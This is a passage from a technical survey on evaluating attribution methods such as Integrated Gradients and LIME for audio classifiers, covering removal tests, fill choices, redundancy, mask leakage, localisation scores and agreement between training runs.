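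A sound was also often sufficient but rarely necessary for Qwen2-Audio to answer "yes". Mixing a sound into a clip for which the model had correctly answered "no" changed the answer to "yes" in 73.1% of cases, but removing a located sound rarely changed a "yes" to "no".

CLAP finds where a sound occurs, but a model may get its evidence elsewhere, so the audit doesn't evaluate attribution maps. The same procedure would work with windows chosen by IG, probably best for short sounds. When Khalooei and Sabokrou removed more and more windows from Qwen2-Audio's clips, they had to remove less of the clip if they followed CLAP's order instead of a random one. The difference was 11.6 percentage points for brief sounds but only 1.7 points for continuous ones. Cutting four seconds from a ten-second clip of steady rain leaves six seconds of rain, so a small drop there is little evidence against a map.

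## When removal tests mislead

Suppose that silencing the bark in the kitchen clip lowers the "dog" score. To conclude that the classifier relied on the bark, and that a map highlighting the bark is correct, we need four premises:

1. Removing what drives a decision changes the output.
2. The fill adds no evidence of its own.
3. No other region carries the same evidence.
4. The classifier behaves normally on the altered clip.

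A removal test can err in either direction when one of its premises fails. If the clip contains a second bark, removing the one that the map highlights may barely change the score, so a correct map can look wrong. A wrong map can look right when the audio used to fill the gap sounds like something else, because the fill itself lowers the score.

### Redundant evidence and joint evidence

Let $u$ and $v$ be the strengths of two cues, such as two barks. Suppose one classifier needs only one of the cues and computes $\min(1, u+v)$, while another needs both and computes $uv$. Both give 1 at $u = v = 1$ and 0 on the silent baseline.

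On the straight path, $u$ and $v$ both equal $\alpha$. For $\min(1, u+v)$, the gradient of each cue is 1 until $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0 afterwards, so it averages 0.5. For $uv$, the gradient of each cue is the strength of the other, which also averages 0.5. IG therefore gives the same scores for both classifiers, but ablation gives opposite results:

| | $\min(1, u+v)$ | $uv$ |
|---|---|---|
| IG scores for $u$ and $v$ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
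| Drop without $u$ | 0 | 1 |
| Drop without $v$ | 0 | 1 |
| Drop without both | 1 | 1 |
| Deletion area | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Insertion area | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The "either" classifier violates the premises about removal and redundancy together, since each bark contributes to the decision but neither is necessary.

The two cues are interchangeable, so every ranking of them gives the same deletion area, and 0.75 is the best that any method can reach on the "either" classifier. The areas are therefore not evidence of a flaw in the map. They depend on how redundant a classifier's evidence is, so comparing methods only makes sense on the same classifier and the same clips.

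The best reply is to remove regions jointly as well as singly. If $D_u$, $D_v$ and $D_{uv}$ are the drops without $u$, without $v$ and without both, then

$$D_{uv} - D_u - D_v$$

is 1 for the "either" classifier and −1 for the one that needs both. It would be 0 if the cues contributed independently. This recovers exactly the information that the IG scores lack.

The number of combinations to test in joint removal grows quickly. Ten one-second segments form 45 pairs and 1,023 groups of any size. An attribution map can suggest which groups to try, and a deletion curve already removes regions cumulatively, so it detects two redundant barks early if the map ranks both highly. Some evidence is also spread too widely to remove in a few pieces. Hooker and colleagues concede that with completely redundant features, accuracy in their retraining test might not fall until all of them are removed.

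Shen and colleagues suggest that models recognising spoken commands depend on particular words, whereas models identifying a speaker or the speaker's gender may use redundant cues throughout the utterance. If so, silencing one word is a fair test of an attribution map for command recognition but a weak test of one for speaker identification. Removing most of the utterance would be a stronger test for speaker identification, but the classifier's input would then be mostly replacement audio.

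Redundancy also causes problems for feature rankings before any ablation. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning that they rise and fall together. Faithfulness conflicts with stability when two equally accurate classifiers rely on different members of a redundant pair, because a faithful ranking has to change from one classifier to the other.

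### Five fills for a singing-voice detector

Removal tests assume that the fill replacing the removed input adds no evidence. This is doubtful, since García-Peguinho and colleagues found no neutral fill for AudioSet classifiers. *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening* (Mishra, Benetos and colleagues, 2020) measured how much the choice of fill can change an explanation.

One study examined SoundLIME, a version of LIME for audio. SoundLIME divides a clip into segments, replaces random combinations of them with filler values, and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which segments remain. The segments with the largest weights form the explanation. The classifier in the study was a nine-layer network that detects singing. It takes a normalised log-mel spectrogram of about 1.6 seconds and estimates the probability that someone is singing in the middle frame.

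Mishra and colleagues divided each excerpt into ten segments, either in time or in frequency, and compared five fills:

- the value zero
- the lowest value in the whole dataset
- the lowest value in the excerpt
- the average value in the excerpt
- Gaussian noise, standardised in each frequency band

They first checked that differences between explanations would not come from random sampling. They ran SoundLIME five times on each excerpt and counted the different segments that appeared among the top three, which would be three for a fully stable method. With zero fill, the median fell to four at 50,000 random samples, and they used 70,000 from then on. Ten segments allow only 1,024 different masks, so with a fixed fill one could run every mask once, with much less computation and no random variation. Explanations that used the dataset minimum as the fill mostly stayed unstable, so they left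 it out of the larger tests.

Only one of eight excerpts from two music collections, Jamendo and RWC, had a segment that appeared in all five explanations. Two random choices of three segments out of ten share 0.9 segments on average. In the published lists, the zero-fill and noise-fill explanations shared about 0.6, no more than chance, while the zero-fill and mean-fill explanations shared about 1.6. Eight excerpts are too few to trust these averages, but 800 excerpts from Jamendo and 1,000 from RWC showed the same pattern. The mean-fill explanations were closest to the zero-fill ones, and the noise-fill explanations often shared no segments with the zero-fill ones.

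The normalisation may explain why zero and mean fill agree. If the program writes zeros into the normalised spectrogram, then, as in the Audio Spectrogram Transformer, they represent the average level of the training data rather than silence. Mishra and colleagues warn that zeros in a log-mel spectrogram can make quiet regions louder.

To find out which fill worked best, they built excerpts in which the position of the singing was known. The ccMixter collection has separate vocal and instrumental tracks for 50 songs. They took instrumental excerpts, replaced three of the ten time segments with singing from the same moment of the same song, and made 2,000 such excerpts. They kept the 656 in which the detector correctly reported singing, and compared SoundLIME's top three segments with the three that contained it:

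| Fill | All three correct | At least two correct |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the excerpt | about 34% | 83.7% |
| Zero | 23.9% | 80.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 18.4% | 80.0% |
| Lowest value in the excerpt | 7.2% | 62.7% |
| Random choice (calculated) | 0.8% | 18.3% |

The best fill produced nearly five times as many complete matches as the worst. The choice of fill mattered much less for finding two of the three segments, where the other three fills were about equal. The quietest fill did worst, which counts against the assumption that near-silence is the natural stand-in for absent sound.

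These results concern LIME, which masks whole blocks, so the ranking of fills may not apply to IG's baselines. The ranking is more relevant to the deletion tests that people use to check IG.

Matching the known singing is also different from being faithful to the detector. The detector judges only the middle frame, so it may ignore singing at the edge of the excerpt. A faithful explanation would then omit that segment, and this comparison would count the omission as an error. The joins between vocal and instrumental segments may also have influenced the detector. Mishra and colleagues note that the detector was trained on voices mixed with instruments, unlike these excerpts, which may have lowered the match rates.

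Choosing a fill by its agreement with labels carries a further risk. If the detector relied on a shortcut, such as producers turning down the guitars during a verse, this procedure would favour a fill that hides the shortcut and highlights the singing.

Mean fill doesn't always work well, either. In tests on photographs, *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) found that filling each segment with its own average colour hid less information from the classifier than using one colour for all segments, especially when the segments were small. The singing result is consistent with this, because Mishra and colleagues used one average for the whole excerpt. The photograph result suggests that averaging within each short segment would be a poor fill for sound, since the average of a 160-millisecond segment preserves much of its content.

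When a recording's separate tracks are available, the best way to remove a sound is to remix the recording without it, because this needs no fill. Otherwise, it is best to repeat the ablation with several fills in place of the removed audio and rely only on drops in the model's score that occur with all of them.

### When the method and the test share a fill

A test can also favour an attribution method because both use the same stand-in for absence. Take a classifier that adds the energies of two bands, $F = u + v$, and a clip with $u = 3$ and $v = 2$. Compute IG once from silence, $(0, 0)$, and once from a steady hum, $(2, 0)$. Then replace each band with its value in silence or in the hum, and record the drop in output:

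| | Low band $u$ | High band $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| IG from silence | 3 | 2 |
| IG from the hum | 1 | 2 |
| Drop with silence as fill | 3 | 2 |
| Drop with the hum as fill | 1 | 2 |

Each map predicts the drops perfectly when the test fills the removed bands with that map's baseline, but ranks the bands in the wrong order when the test uses the other map's baseline. Both maps are correct for their own baselines, so the choice of fill determines which one scores better.

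García-Peguinho and colleagues call this kind of evaluation circular, and cite work in which an evaluation's settings could be chosen to produce any ranking of methods. They therefore avoided faithfulness tests in their own study. A similar circularity explains why occlusion led in Buck and colleagues' machine-sound test.

The remedy is to test every baseline with every fill. If IG from silence outperforms another method only when the fill is silence, the result may be circular. If it also does better with noise and mean fills, a match between baseline and fill can't explain the advantage. When a map computed from silence fails to predict the effect of silencing a region, a mismatch between baseline and fill can't be the cause, and the likely causes are redundancy, interactions or a poor approximation of the integral.

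### Unfamiliar inputs

Removing part of a clip can produce an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in the training data. The model's output may then fall because the clip is strange. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) examines this problem in pixel flipping, the deletion test for images, by including random removal in a comparison of attribution methods. It concludes that the output falls both because informative pixels are lost and because the remaining pixels become isolated, and that these two effects need to be separated.

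IG seems especially exposed to this problem. In a pixel-flipping test on two image networks, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) found that removing pixels in IG's order lowered the score by far the fastest at first, but that the score then stopped falling. The review links this to adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that fool a network. On that reading, removing some of the pixels that IG ranks highest confuses the network even though the object stays visible. Occlusion and LRP did not have this problem. A steep early drop can therefore mean that a map highlights inputs whose removal confuses the network, rather than the evidence the network uses. Zeroing a few scattered samples in a waveform could have the same effect.

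The front end can also spread the change beyond the removed region. Librosa's default floor depends on the loudest point of the clip, so removing a bark that peaks at −10 decibels from the waveform can lower the floor. If the loudest remaining sound is at −30 decibels, silent passages that came out at −90 now come out at −100, which unintentionally changes the network's input there. Applying the fill after the floor is applied, or setting a fixed floor in advance, prevents this.

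The strongest reply is that training with SpecAugment prepares some audio networks for missing input, as the smaller off-axis displacement under zero fill suggested. It is reasonable to trust a deletion test more when its masks resemble those used in training. This justifies removing whole frequency bands or continuous stretches of time, but not thousands of isolated spectrogram cells.

Another approach avoids filling the removed parts with foreign material. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses images containing a planted feature that the network has learned to associate with a label, and restores the highlighted pixels to their values in the clean image. An audio version could mix a faint beep into some training recordings and label those recordings "dog". To test a map, one would restore the original samples in the regions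 the map highlights and check whether the "dog" label disappears. The altered clip would then contain only material from the two versions of the recording. However, a method may find a planted beep easily and still fail on the more complex evidence for a real bark.

### Reading the shape of the mask

Even a silent gap carries information through its position and shape. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of reversing-alarm clips and dog clips, and the attribution maps correctly highlight evenly spaced beeps in each alarm clip and a single bark in each dog clip. If someone silences all the highlighted sounds and retrains a classifier on the edited clips, the classifier can still tell the two kinds apart, because the alarm clips have regularly spaced gaps and the dog clips have only one gap.

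Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe this leakage with mutual information, written $I$, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. Let $C$ be the label, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered input. Then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining sound, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask alone. The third is the information the mask would add to the altered input.

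In the example, the label carries 1 bit of information. The remaining sound contributes 0 bits and the mask contributes 1. Because the gaps are audible, the altered clip already reveals the mask, so the last term is 0. The total is therefore 1 bit, and the retrained classifier can be perfect even though the map marked all of the evidence. If the fill were undetectable, the altered clip would reveal nothing about the mask, so the last term would be 1 and the total would be 0.

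The effect is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a network to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using only the masks from IG and its variants, not the pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for the full images.

Their remedy, a test called ROAD (remove and debias), fills in missing pixels in a way that is hard to detect. It sets each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for those directly beside, above or below it and 1/12 for the diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. Where several neighbouring pixels are missing, it solves the equations for all of them together.

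To test the remedy, Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods in two ways, by removing the most important pixels first and by removing the least important first. The two rankings were unrelated with a constant fill (correlation −0.01), but their correlation rose to 0.61 with the new fill. The new fill also made the rankings with and without retraining agree more closely. Their correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.84 for one order of removal and from 0.09 to 0.94 for the other. They conclude that retraining is unnecessary with this fill, and skipping it cuts computing time by about 99%.

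The experiments used photographs, in which adjacent pixels had a correlation of 0.89. In a spectrogram, averaging neighbours works well along a steady tone but blurs the gaps between harmonics. Across a missing block of two seconds, it would blend the sounds on either side into a smooth transition, which a network could learn to recognise. If the missing cells are scattered through a bark, averaging the surviving cells largely restores the bark. The fill can then be hard to detect, and a correct attribution map looks wrong because the evidence it marked has been put back.

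A network that hasn't been retrained on masked audio can't have learned which masks go with which labels, but a mask's shape can still affect its output. For example, if a mask cuts gaps at regular intervals into a recording of steady rain, the network might classify the recording as an alarm.

### What retraining tests

Removal tests assume that the classifier behaves normally on altered clips. Retraining it on such clips makes this assumption more plausible, but produces a new classifier that may use different evidence from the original.

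*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* proves that a map with no information about the model can score better than a correct one. In an audio version of the proof, a bark and a hum are each present in a random half of the clips, and the correct label is "dog" whenever there is a bark. The classifier being explained relies on the bark in some clips and the hum in others, at random and equally often, and a correct map marks whichever one it used. After the marked sound is removed, a retrained classifier can still reach 75% accuracy, because the removal doesn't affect the bark in half of the clips. If the map always marks the bark instead, accuracy falls to 50%. The lower accuracy counts as a better score, even though this map is the same for every classifier.

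The same study found that the retraining score was systematically biased towards blurry maps. Blurring the maps of several methods with a small filter improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though the filter had no access to the model or the images and so couldn't add information about the model. A filter that replaces each value with the largest one nearby improved the score in 74. ROAD had the same bias, with improvements in 78 and 76 comparisons, respectively.

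The likely cause is the shape of the removed region. On photographs of birds, removing half the pixels at random left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left it with 28%. Neither removal used any information about the network. Scattered gaps leave enough nearby pixels to reconstruct the picture, whereas a rectangle can hide a whole bird.

The same is probably true of sound, since scattered 10-millisecond gaps leave most of a bark intact. If so, a map averaged over 100-millisecond windows should score better than a map of single samples, even if the averaging only lost detail. Removal tests should therefore use the same window length for every method and for the random control. The bias also makes some published comparisons harder to interpret. Kim and Lee report that spectral IG ranked first under ROAD on three image networks, but it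 would help to know how smooth its maps are compared with those of the other methods.

### A theorem about complete and linear methods

These problems all concern the test, but there are also limits to what one can infer from the attributions themselves. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for many methods including IG, using attributions to answer questions such as whether the "dog" score would rise if the bark were slightly louder may be no better than guessing.

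The theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Linearity here has a narrower sense than the axiom for path methods. It requires that if a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution is the one its own function would get alone. IG has both properties, and so does SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value.

One feature is enough to show the idea. Let $x$ be the level of a bark, with a clip at $x = 1$ and silence at 0. By completeness, IG gives the bark $F(1) - F(0)$, whatever happens in between. Three models can then agree on the attribution and differ in how they respond to a slightly quieter bark:

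| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Rises to 1.2 at $x = 0.8$, then falls | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rises to 1 at $x = 0.5$, then stays flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

We can't tell from an attribution of 1 whether turning the bark down by a tenth would lower the output, raise it or leave it unchanged. Conversely, two models can behave identically near the clip and get different attributions because they respond differently to the baseline.

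The general result needs two assumptions. The baseline must have a value for the feature that lies outside the range of changes in question, as silence does when the question is about small changes in volume. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the clip with straight-line pieces elsewhere, which ReLU networks of moderate size can do. Bilodeau and colleagues then show that, for any rule that answers a yes-or-no question from the attributions,

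$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Here sensitivity is the lowest probability of a correct "yes" over all models for which the answer is yes, and specificity is the lowest probability of a correct "no" over all models for which the answer is no. A coin toss has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5, while always answering "yes" has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. In both cases the two values sum to 1, and no rule based on the attributions can guarantee a higher sum.

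Bilodeau and colleagues give evidence that the problem extends beyond the worst-case models in their proof. For a simple family of polynomials with random coefficients, they prove that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope in 25 to 50% of cases, given a suitable baseline. They also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, changing one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

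The image tests changed single pixels, so they don't show how well IG would work with a whole second of sound. But the theorem extends to groups of features, and its assumptions don't exclude audio.

The theorem applies only partly to ablation, because replacing a feature with its baseline value is a larger change than the theorem covers. In a model with a single feature, IG still predicts the effect of that replacement exactly. With two features this is no longer true, as the equal scores for $\min(1, u+v)$ and $uv$ show.

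Despite the theorem, attributions do show how a linear model's output changes with its input. The plain gradient correctly predicts the effect of very small changes, although on saturated inputs it fails to predict the effect of removing a sound. Knowing more about a particular model could also rule out the misleading alternatives.

The most general option is to run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. Suppose that the output can't change faster than $L$ per unit of a feature, and that we want to know whether it ever reaches $\varepsilon$ as the feature moves by up to $\delta$ from a starting point where the output is 0. With $n$ random trials, the probability of detecting this is at least

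$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

and there are no false alarms. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $L\delta = 0.1$, ten trials give 89% and twenty give 99%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90% in one example.

Ablation is a form of this direct approach. Running the classifier on a clip with one second silenced shows what it returns for that clip, however strange the clip may be. We need the premises about fill, redundancy and normal behaviour only when we use the result to explain the decision on the original recording.

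## Agreement with labelled events and between training runs

Ablation tests an attribution map by changing the clip. Two less demanding checks leave the clip unchanged. Comparing the map with the labelled times of the sounds measures localisation, and comparing the maps of several networks trained on the same data measures reliability. Neither check measures faithfulness, and it is easy to construct cases where maps have one of these three properties but lack another.

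Suppose a classifier recognises dogs by the echo of a bark in a room. The bark lasts from 2.0 to 2.5 seconds and its echo from 2.5 to 3.5 seconds. A faithful attribution map marks the echo, so it doesn't overlap with the labelled bark and gets the worst possible localisation score.

Suppose a method always marks the loudest frames, whatever the classifier does. Its maps are the same for every network, so it is perfectly reliable, and if the bark is the loudest sound in the clip, the maps are also well localised. But they would be the same even for an untrained network, so they contain no information about what a particular network relies on.

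| | Faithful | Well localised | Same map after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct map of the echo classifier | Yes | No | Only if the new network also uses the echo |
| Map of the loudest frames | No | Only if the event is the loudest sound | Yes |

### Using IG to find when sounds occur

Dumpis and Virtanen tested localisation with a classifier that had learned only which sounds a clip contained, never when they occurred. The 97 synthetic test clips contained sounds of 0.25 to 4.2 seconds, mixed 15 to 25 decibels above household noise. With silence as the baseline and 50 steps, they computed a score for each 100-millisecond frame and marked the frames above a threshold. Let $M$ be the marked frames and $G$ the frames in which the sound is present. Their main measure is intersection over union:

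$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap G|}{|M \cup G|}$$

If the map marks seconds 2 to 4 and the dog barks from 3 to 5, the intersection over union (IoU) is 1/3. A second reported measure, pointing accuracy, is the share of maps in which the frame with the highest attribution falls inside the labelled event.

The reference methods include two versions of the same network, which returns a score for every 0.32 seconds of audio. The weakly supervised version was trained on clip labels alone, and the strongly supervised version was also trained on event times.

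| Method | IoU | Pointing accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.39 | 82.6% |
| Weakly supervised frame-level network | 0.42 | 97.3% |
| Strongly supervised frame-level network | 0.45 | 97.9% |
| Random scores | 0.19 | 28.3% |
| Signal energy | 0.16 | 15.9% |

IG has twice the IoU of random scores, so its maps clearly contain information about when the sounds occur. It is less clear how close IG comes to the frame-level networks. Dumpis and Virtanen tuned the threshold on separate validation clips, and IG did best when the top 44% of frames were marked. With the more common top 20%, its IoU was 0.34. The table shows IG at its best threshold but lists the frame-level networks at 0.42 and 0.45, far below the best values in the paper's text, 0.54 and 0.65. With every method at its best, IG trails by 0.15 and 0.26 rather than 0.03 and 0.06. Dumpis and Virtanen don't explain the discrepancy.

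The IoU of 0.65 is hard to reconcile with the reported threshold, which marks the top 72% of frames. If that means 72% of each clip, the sounds must fill at least 47% of a clip on average for the IoU to reach 0.65. But a random frame falls inside the sound 28.3% of the time, which suggests that the sounds fill only about 28%. The threshold may therefore mean something different for the frame-level networks, such as a fixed fraction of the score.

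Marking a fixed share of frames also penalises short sounds. A one-second bark fills 10 of 100 frames, so if 44 are marked, even a perfect ranking gets an IoU of only 10/44, or 0.23. IG scored 0.67 on electric shavers and 0.20 on dishes. Dumpis and Virtanen suggest that the classifier's max pooling contributes to such differences. It keeps only the strongest moment for each internal feature, so IG may mark peaks rather than whole events. That is plausible, but differences in the length of the sounds could produce the same pattern even if the maps were equally good.

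Some results are more favourable to IG than the overall scores. The paper describes those scores as averages over classes, but the ten class scores average 0.46 for IG, 0.47 for the weakly supervised network and 0.49 for the strongly supervised one. On dogs, IG reached 0.45, compared with 0.32 and 0.34 for the frame-level networks. However, IG was scored only on sounds that the classifier had detected, which excludes 44% of the dogs and 85% of the blenders. Its IoU of 0.63 for blenders therefore comes from very few clips.

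Signal energy is the control for loudness, but its pointing accuracy is only 15.9%, well below random. This is hard to reconcile with sounds at least 15 decibels above the background, because in a clip with one such sound, the loudest frame should almost always fall inside it. Until someone explains this number, the comparison is weak evidence that IG does more than find loud frames.

The frame with the highest IG attribution fell outside the labelled sound in about one case in six. In those cases, the attribution map may have been wrong, or the classifier may have used something outside the sound, such as the echo. Silencing those frames and running the classifier again would help to tell which, but Dumpis and Virtanen did not run an ablation or try a second baseline.

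### When the labels are a poor answer key

Labelled times stand in for the correct explanation, which nobody knows. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) explain in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* that this assumes the classifier uses every part of the labelled event and nothing outside it.

They consider the second assumption unlikely to hold, and tested how much this matters with a network that counts kick-drum hits. Each hit has most of its energy at the start, but the label covers the whole recording of the hit. They explained the network by masking random stretches of sound and fitting a simpler model to its outputs. They scored each map by its AUC, here the chance that a frame inside a hit ranks above one outside. When they kept only the first 0.25 seconds of each label, the best method's AUC rose to nearly 1 and the ranking of the six methods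 stayed the same, so on this dataset the overlong labels lowered the scores but didn't affect the ranking.

Localisation and faithfulness tests disagreed in the same experiments. For the drum network, a variant of KernelSHAP ranked best when Bolaños and colleagues removed the top-ranked segments and measured the drop in score, but worst by AUC. They conclude that removal tests can't replace labels. But the disagreement alone doesn't show which test is wrong, because a removal test depends on what fills the removed segments and the AUC depends on the labels.

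The assumption that all the evidence lies inside the event is more dangerous, because it fails when a classifier has learned a shortcut. In another test, Bolaños and colleagues added coughs to the "happy" recordings in an emotional speech dataset. Training on these recordings raised the network's AUC for recognising happiness from 0.761 to 0.943, and its maps located the coughs with an AUC of 0.92. If the labels had marked the cheerful words instead, these maps would have scored badly even though they correctly showed what the network was using.

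Shortcuts also arise from sounds that naturally occur together. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, trained networks on AudioSet clips in which one target sound always came with a second sound, such as applause with laughter. They trained others on clips without the second sound, and tested both kinds of network on both kinds of clip. The numbers are recall, averaged over target and non-target clips:

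| Target and second sound | Trained with it: tested with / without | Trained without it: tested with / without |
|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 / 0.868 | 0.801 / 0.899 |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 / 0.797 | 0.821 / 0.856 |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 / 0.713 | 0.845 / 0.762 |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 / 0.767 | 0.813 / 0.807 |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 / 0.579 | 0.829 / 0.829 |

The liquid network lost 0.268 when the speech was absent, while the network trained without speech did equally well on both sets, which is good evidence that the liquid network used speech as a shortcut. The evidence is weaker for birds, because the network trained without wind also lost 0.083 on the windless clips. Those clips may be harder, which could account for nearly half of the 0.176 that the network trained with wind lost. The dog network showed no significant change, so it apparently didn't learn to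 rely on clocks even though every dog clip in its training data had one.

Six audio-language models then described the segments that mattered most to each network. At least four of the six reported laughter in the segments for applause, male speech in those for cars and speaking in those for liquids. Researchers can make the same comparison of recall before using labels to check attributions. If the classifier does much worse when a second sound is absent, the labels for the target sound alone are not a fair test of the attributions.

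### Agreement between nine training runs

Shen and colleagues measured reliability by fine-tuning wav2vec2 nine times for each of three tasks, changing only the random seed. The tasks were telling masculine from feminine speakers, identifying 40 speakers, and recognising the intent of a spoken command (its action, object and location). The networks were similarly accurate, at 99.0% to 99.9%.

For each recording, let $T_i$ be the 20% of positions with the highest scores in network $i$'s map. The agreement between networks $i$ and $j$ is the average over $N$ recordings of the share of positions they have in common:

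$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{|T_i^{(n)} \cap T_j^{(n)}|}{|T_i^{(n)}|}$$

Nine networks form 36 pairs. If two maps each mark 20 of 100 frames, 50% agreement means that they have 10 marked frames in common. Random scores would agree on about 20% of the marked positions.

Shen and colleagues compared IG with the plain gradient, LIME and feature ablation, which silences one short stretch at a time. They computed scores for waveform samples, spectrograms and the vectors from wav2vec2's feature extractor. IG was generally the most consistent method, but its agreement stayed below 50% for most tasks. The exception was speaker gender with the extractor's vectors, where IG's median agreement was about 70%, though it varied widely between pairs. LIME's agreement was mostly just above chance.

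For a fixed network, clip, baseline and number of steps, IG always returns the same map, so disagreements between its maps come from differences between the networks. LIME's explanations also depend on random masks. Mishra and colleagues needed tens of thousands of masks before the explanations became stable, so some of LIME's disagreement may be sampling noise.

For waveforms, agreement can also be low because the scores peak at different points in each cycle of the sound. In the earlier pure-tone example, the scores peak twice per cycle, at points that depend on the angle $\delta$ by which the average gradient runs ahead of the tone. Changing $\delta$ by 36° moves the peaks by 18°. The top 20% of samples form a window 36° wide around each peak, so two networks with $\delta = 0°$ and $\delta = 36°$ share only half of their top samples. Yet both maps mark the same tone, and their total scores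 differ by only 19%.

Summing over frames should remove this disagreement. Shen and colleagues report that aggregating scores over frames or words did not help, which they call surprising. However, their plots of aggregated scores cover only the extractor's vectors, which don't have this oscillation. The same plots for waveforms would be useful.

IG's lead over the plain gradient needs a further check, because its factor $(x_i - x_i')$ is the same for all nine networks. (For the extractor's vectors this holds because Shen and colleagues froze the extractor during training.) In an invented clip of five frames, the factor alone produces agreement:

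| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change from silence | 8 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average gradient, network A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Average gradient, network B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| IG, network A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| IG, network B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The top 20% is one frame. By average gradient, that is frame 3 for one network and frame 4 for the other, so they don't agree at all. By IG, it is frame 1 for both, which changed the most. To that extent, IG behaves like the method that always marks loud frames. The control that Shen and colleagues used shuffles the finished scores, which removes this effect too. A stricter control would shuffle only the average gradients and then multiply them by the real changes. Any agreement that remained would be due to the clip rather than the networks.

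### Masking whole words

The most consistent results came from silencing whole words. Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, describe this method. A program aligns the recording with its transcript, sets the samples of one word to zero, and records how far the probability of the predicted label falls. It then restores the word and moves on to the next. For the command "Turn up the bedroom heat", the falls were:

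| Label | Turn | up | the | bedroom | heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action: increase | 0.250 | 0.545 | 0.260 | 0.139 | 0.021 |
| Object: heat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.550 |
| Location: bedroom | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.087 | 0.997 | 0.323 |

In the map, each label depends most on the word a listener would expect. Unlike IG scores, however, these scores aren't shares of the output. For the location label, they add up to 1.415, more than the whole probability, because the network's output depends partly on "bedroom" and "heat" being present together.

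Pastor and colleagues tested the rankings by silencing the top-ranked words step by step. The probability of the action label fell by 0.619 on average, compared with 0.294 for random rankings. This advantage is large, but some of it comes from the design of the test, as it did for occlusion in the machine-sound test.

In Shen and colleagues' experiment, word masking gave much higher agreement on intent than any method that scored short stretches of audio and then averaged the scores over words. Having fewer units to rank can't explain the advantage, because the averaging methods also ranked whole words, and their agreement never exceeded 60%. Shen and colleagues suggest that the scores of very short, highly redundant stretches are small and noisy, whereas removing a whole word clearly affects the output.

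Masking words gave inconsistent results for identifying speakers or their gender, tasks where the cues are probably redundant. Environmental sounds have no words, but one could mask whole barks or beeps instead. This would probably work best when a label depends on one distinct event, and less well for a steady hum.

### Do equally accurate networks use the same evidence?

Shen and colleagues treat low agreement as a fault of the attribution method. This relies on their stated assumption that networks with the same starting weights and nearly the same accuracy use comparable evidence.

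The assumption can fail completely. Suppose every dog clip contains both a bark of strength $u$ and a hum of strength $v$, each equal to 1, and no other clip contains either. A network that computes $F = u$ and another that computes $F = v$ give identical outputs on every clip. With silence as the baseline, IG correctly gives the bark 1 and the hum 0 for the first network, and the reverse for the second, so the two maps don't agree at all.

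In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) prove a more general result for classifiers with two labels. For any such classifier and any unrelated function that is continuous, bounded and piecewise differentiable, one can build a second classifier that assigns the same labels everywhere but has the unrelated function's gradients, except close to the boundary between the labels. The construction adds a constant to the unrelated function wherever the label is "yes" and subtracts one wherever it is "no", which gives the output the correct sign without changing its gradients.

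The theorem is about gradients at single points, so it applies directly to the plain gradient. IG is partly protected, because its path from silence to a bark has to cross the decision boundary, which the two classifiers share. The theorem also doesn't imply that training produces such pairs, so Black and colleagues tested this with plain gradients. On a seizure-detection dataset, two networks trained with different seeds shared only 12% of their top five features for the same input, while two different inputs to the same network shared 14%. On census data the networks shared 83%, so the problem depends heavily on the data. Averaging the maps of several networks raised the agreement, but an averaged map describes the group rather than any single network.

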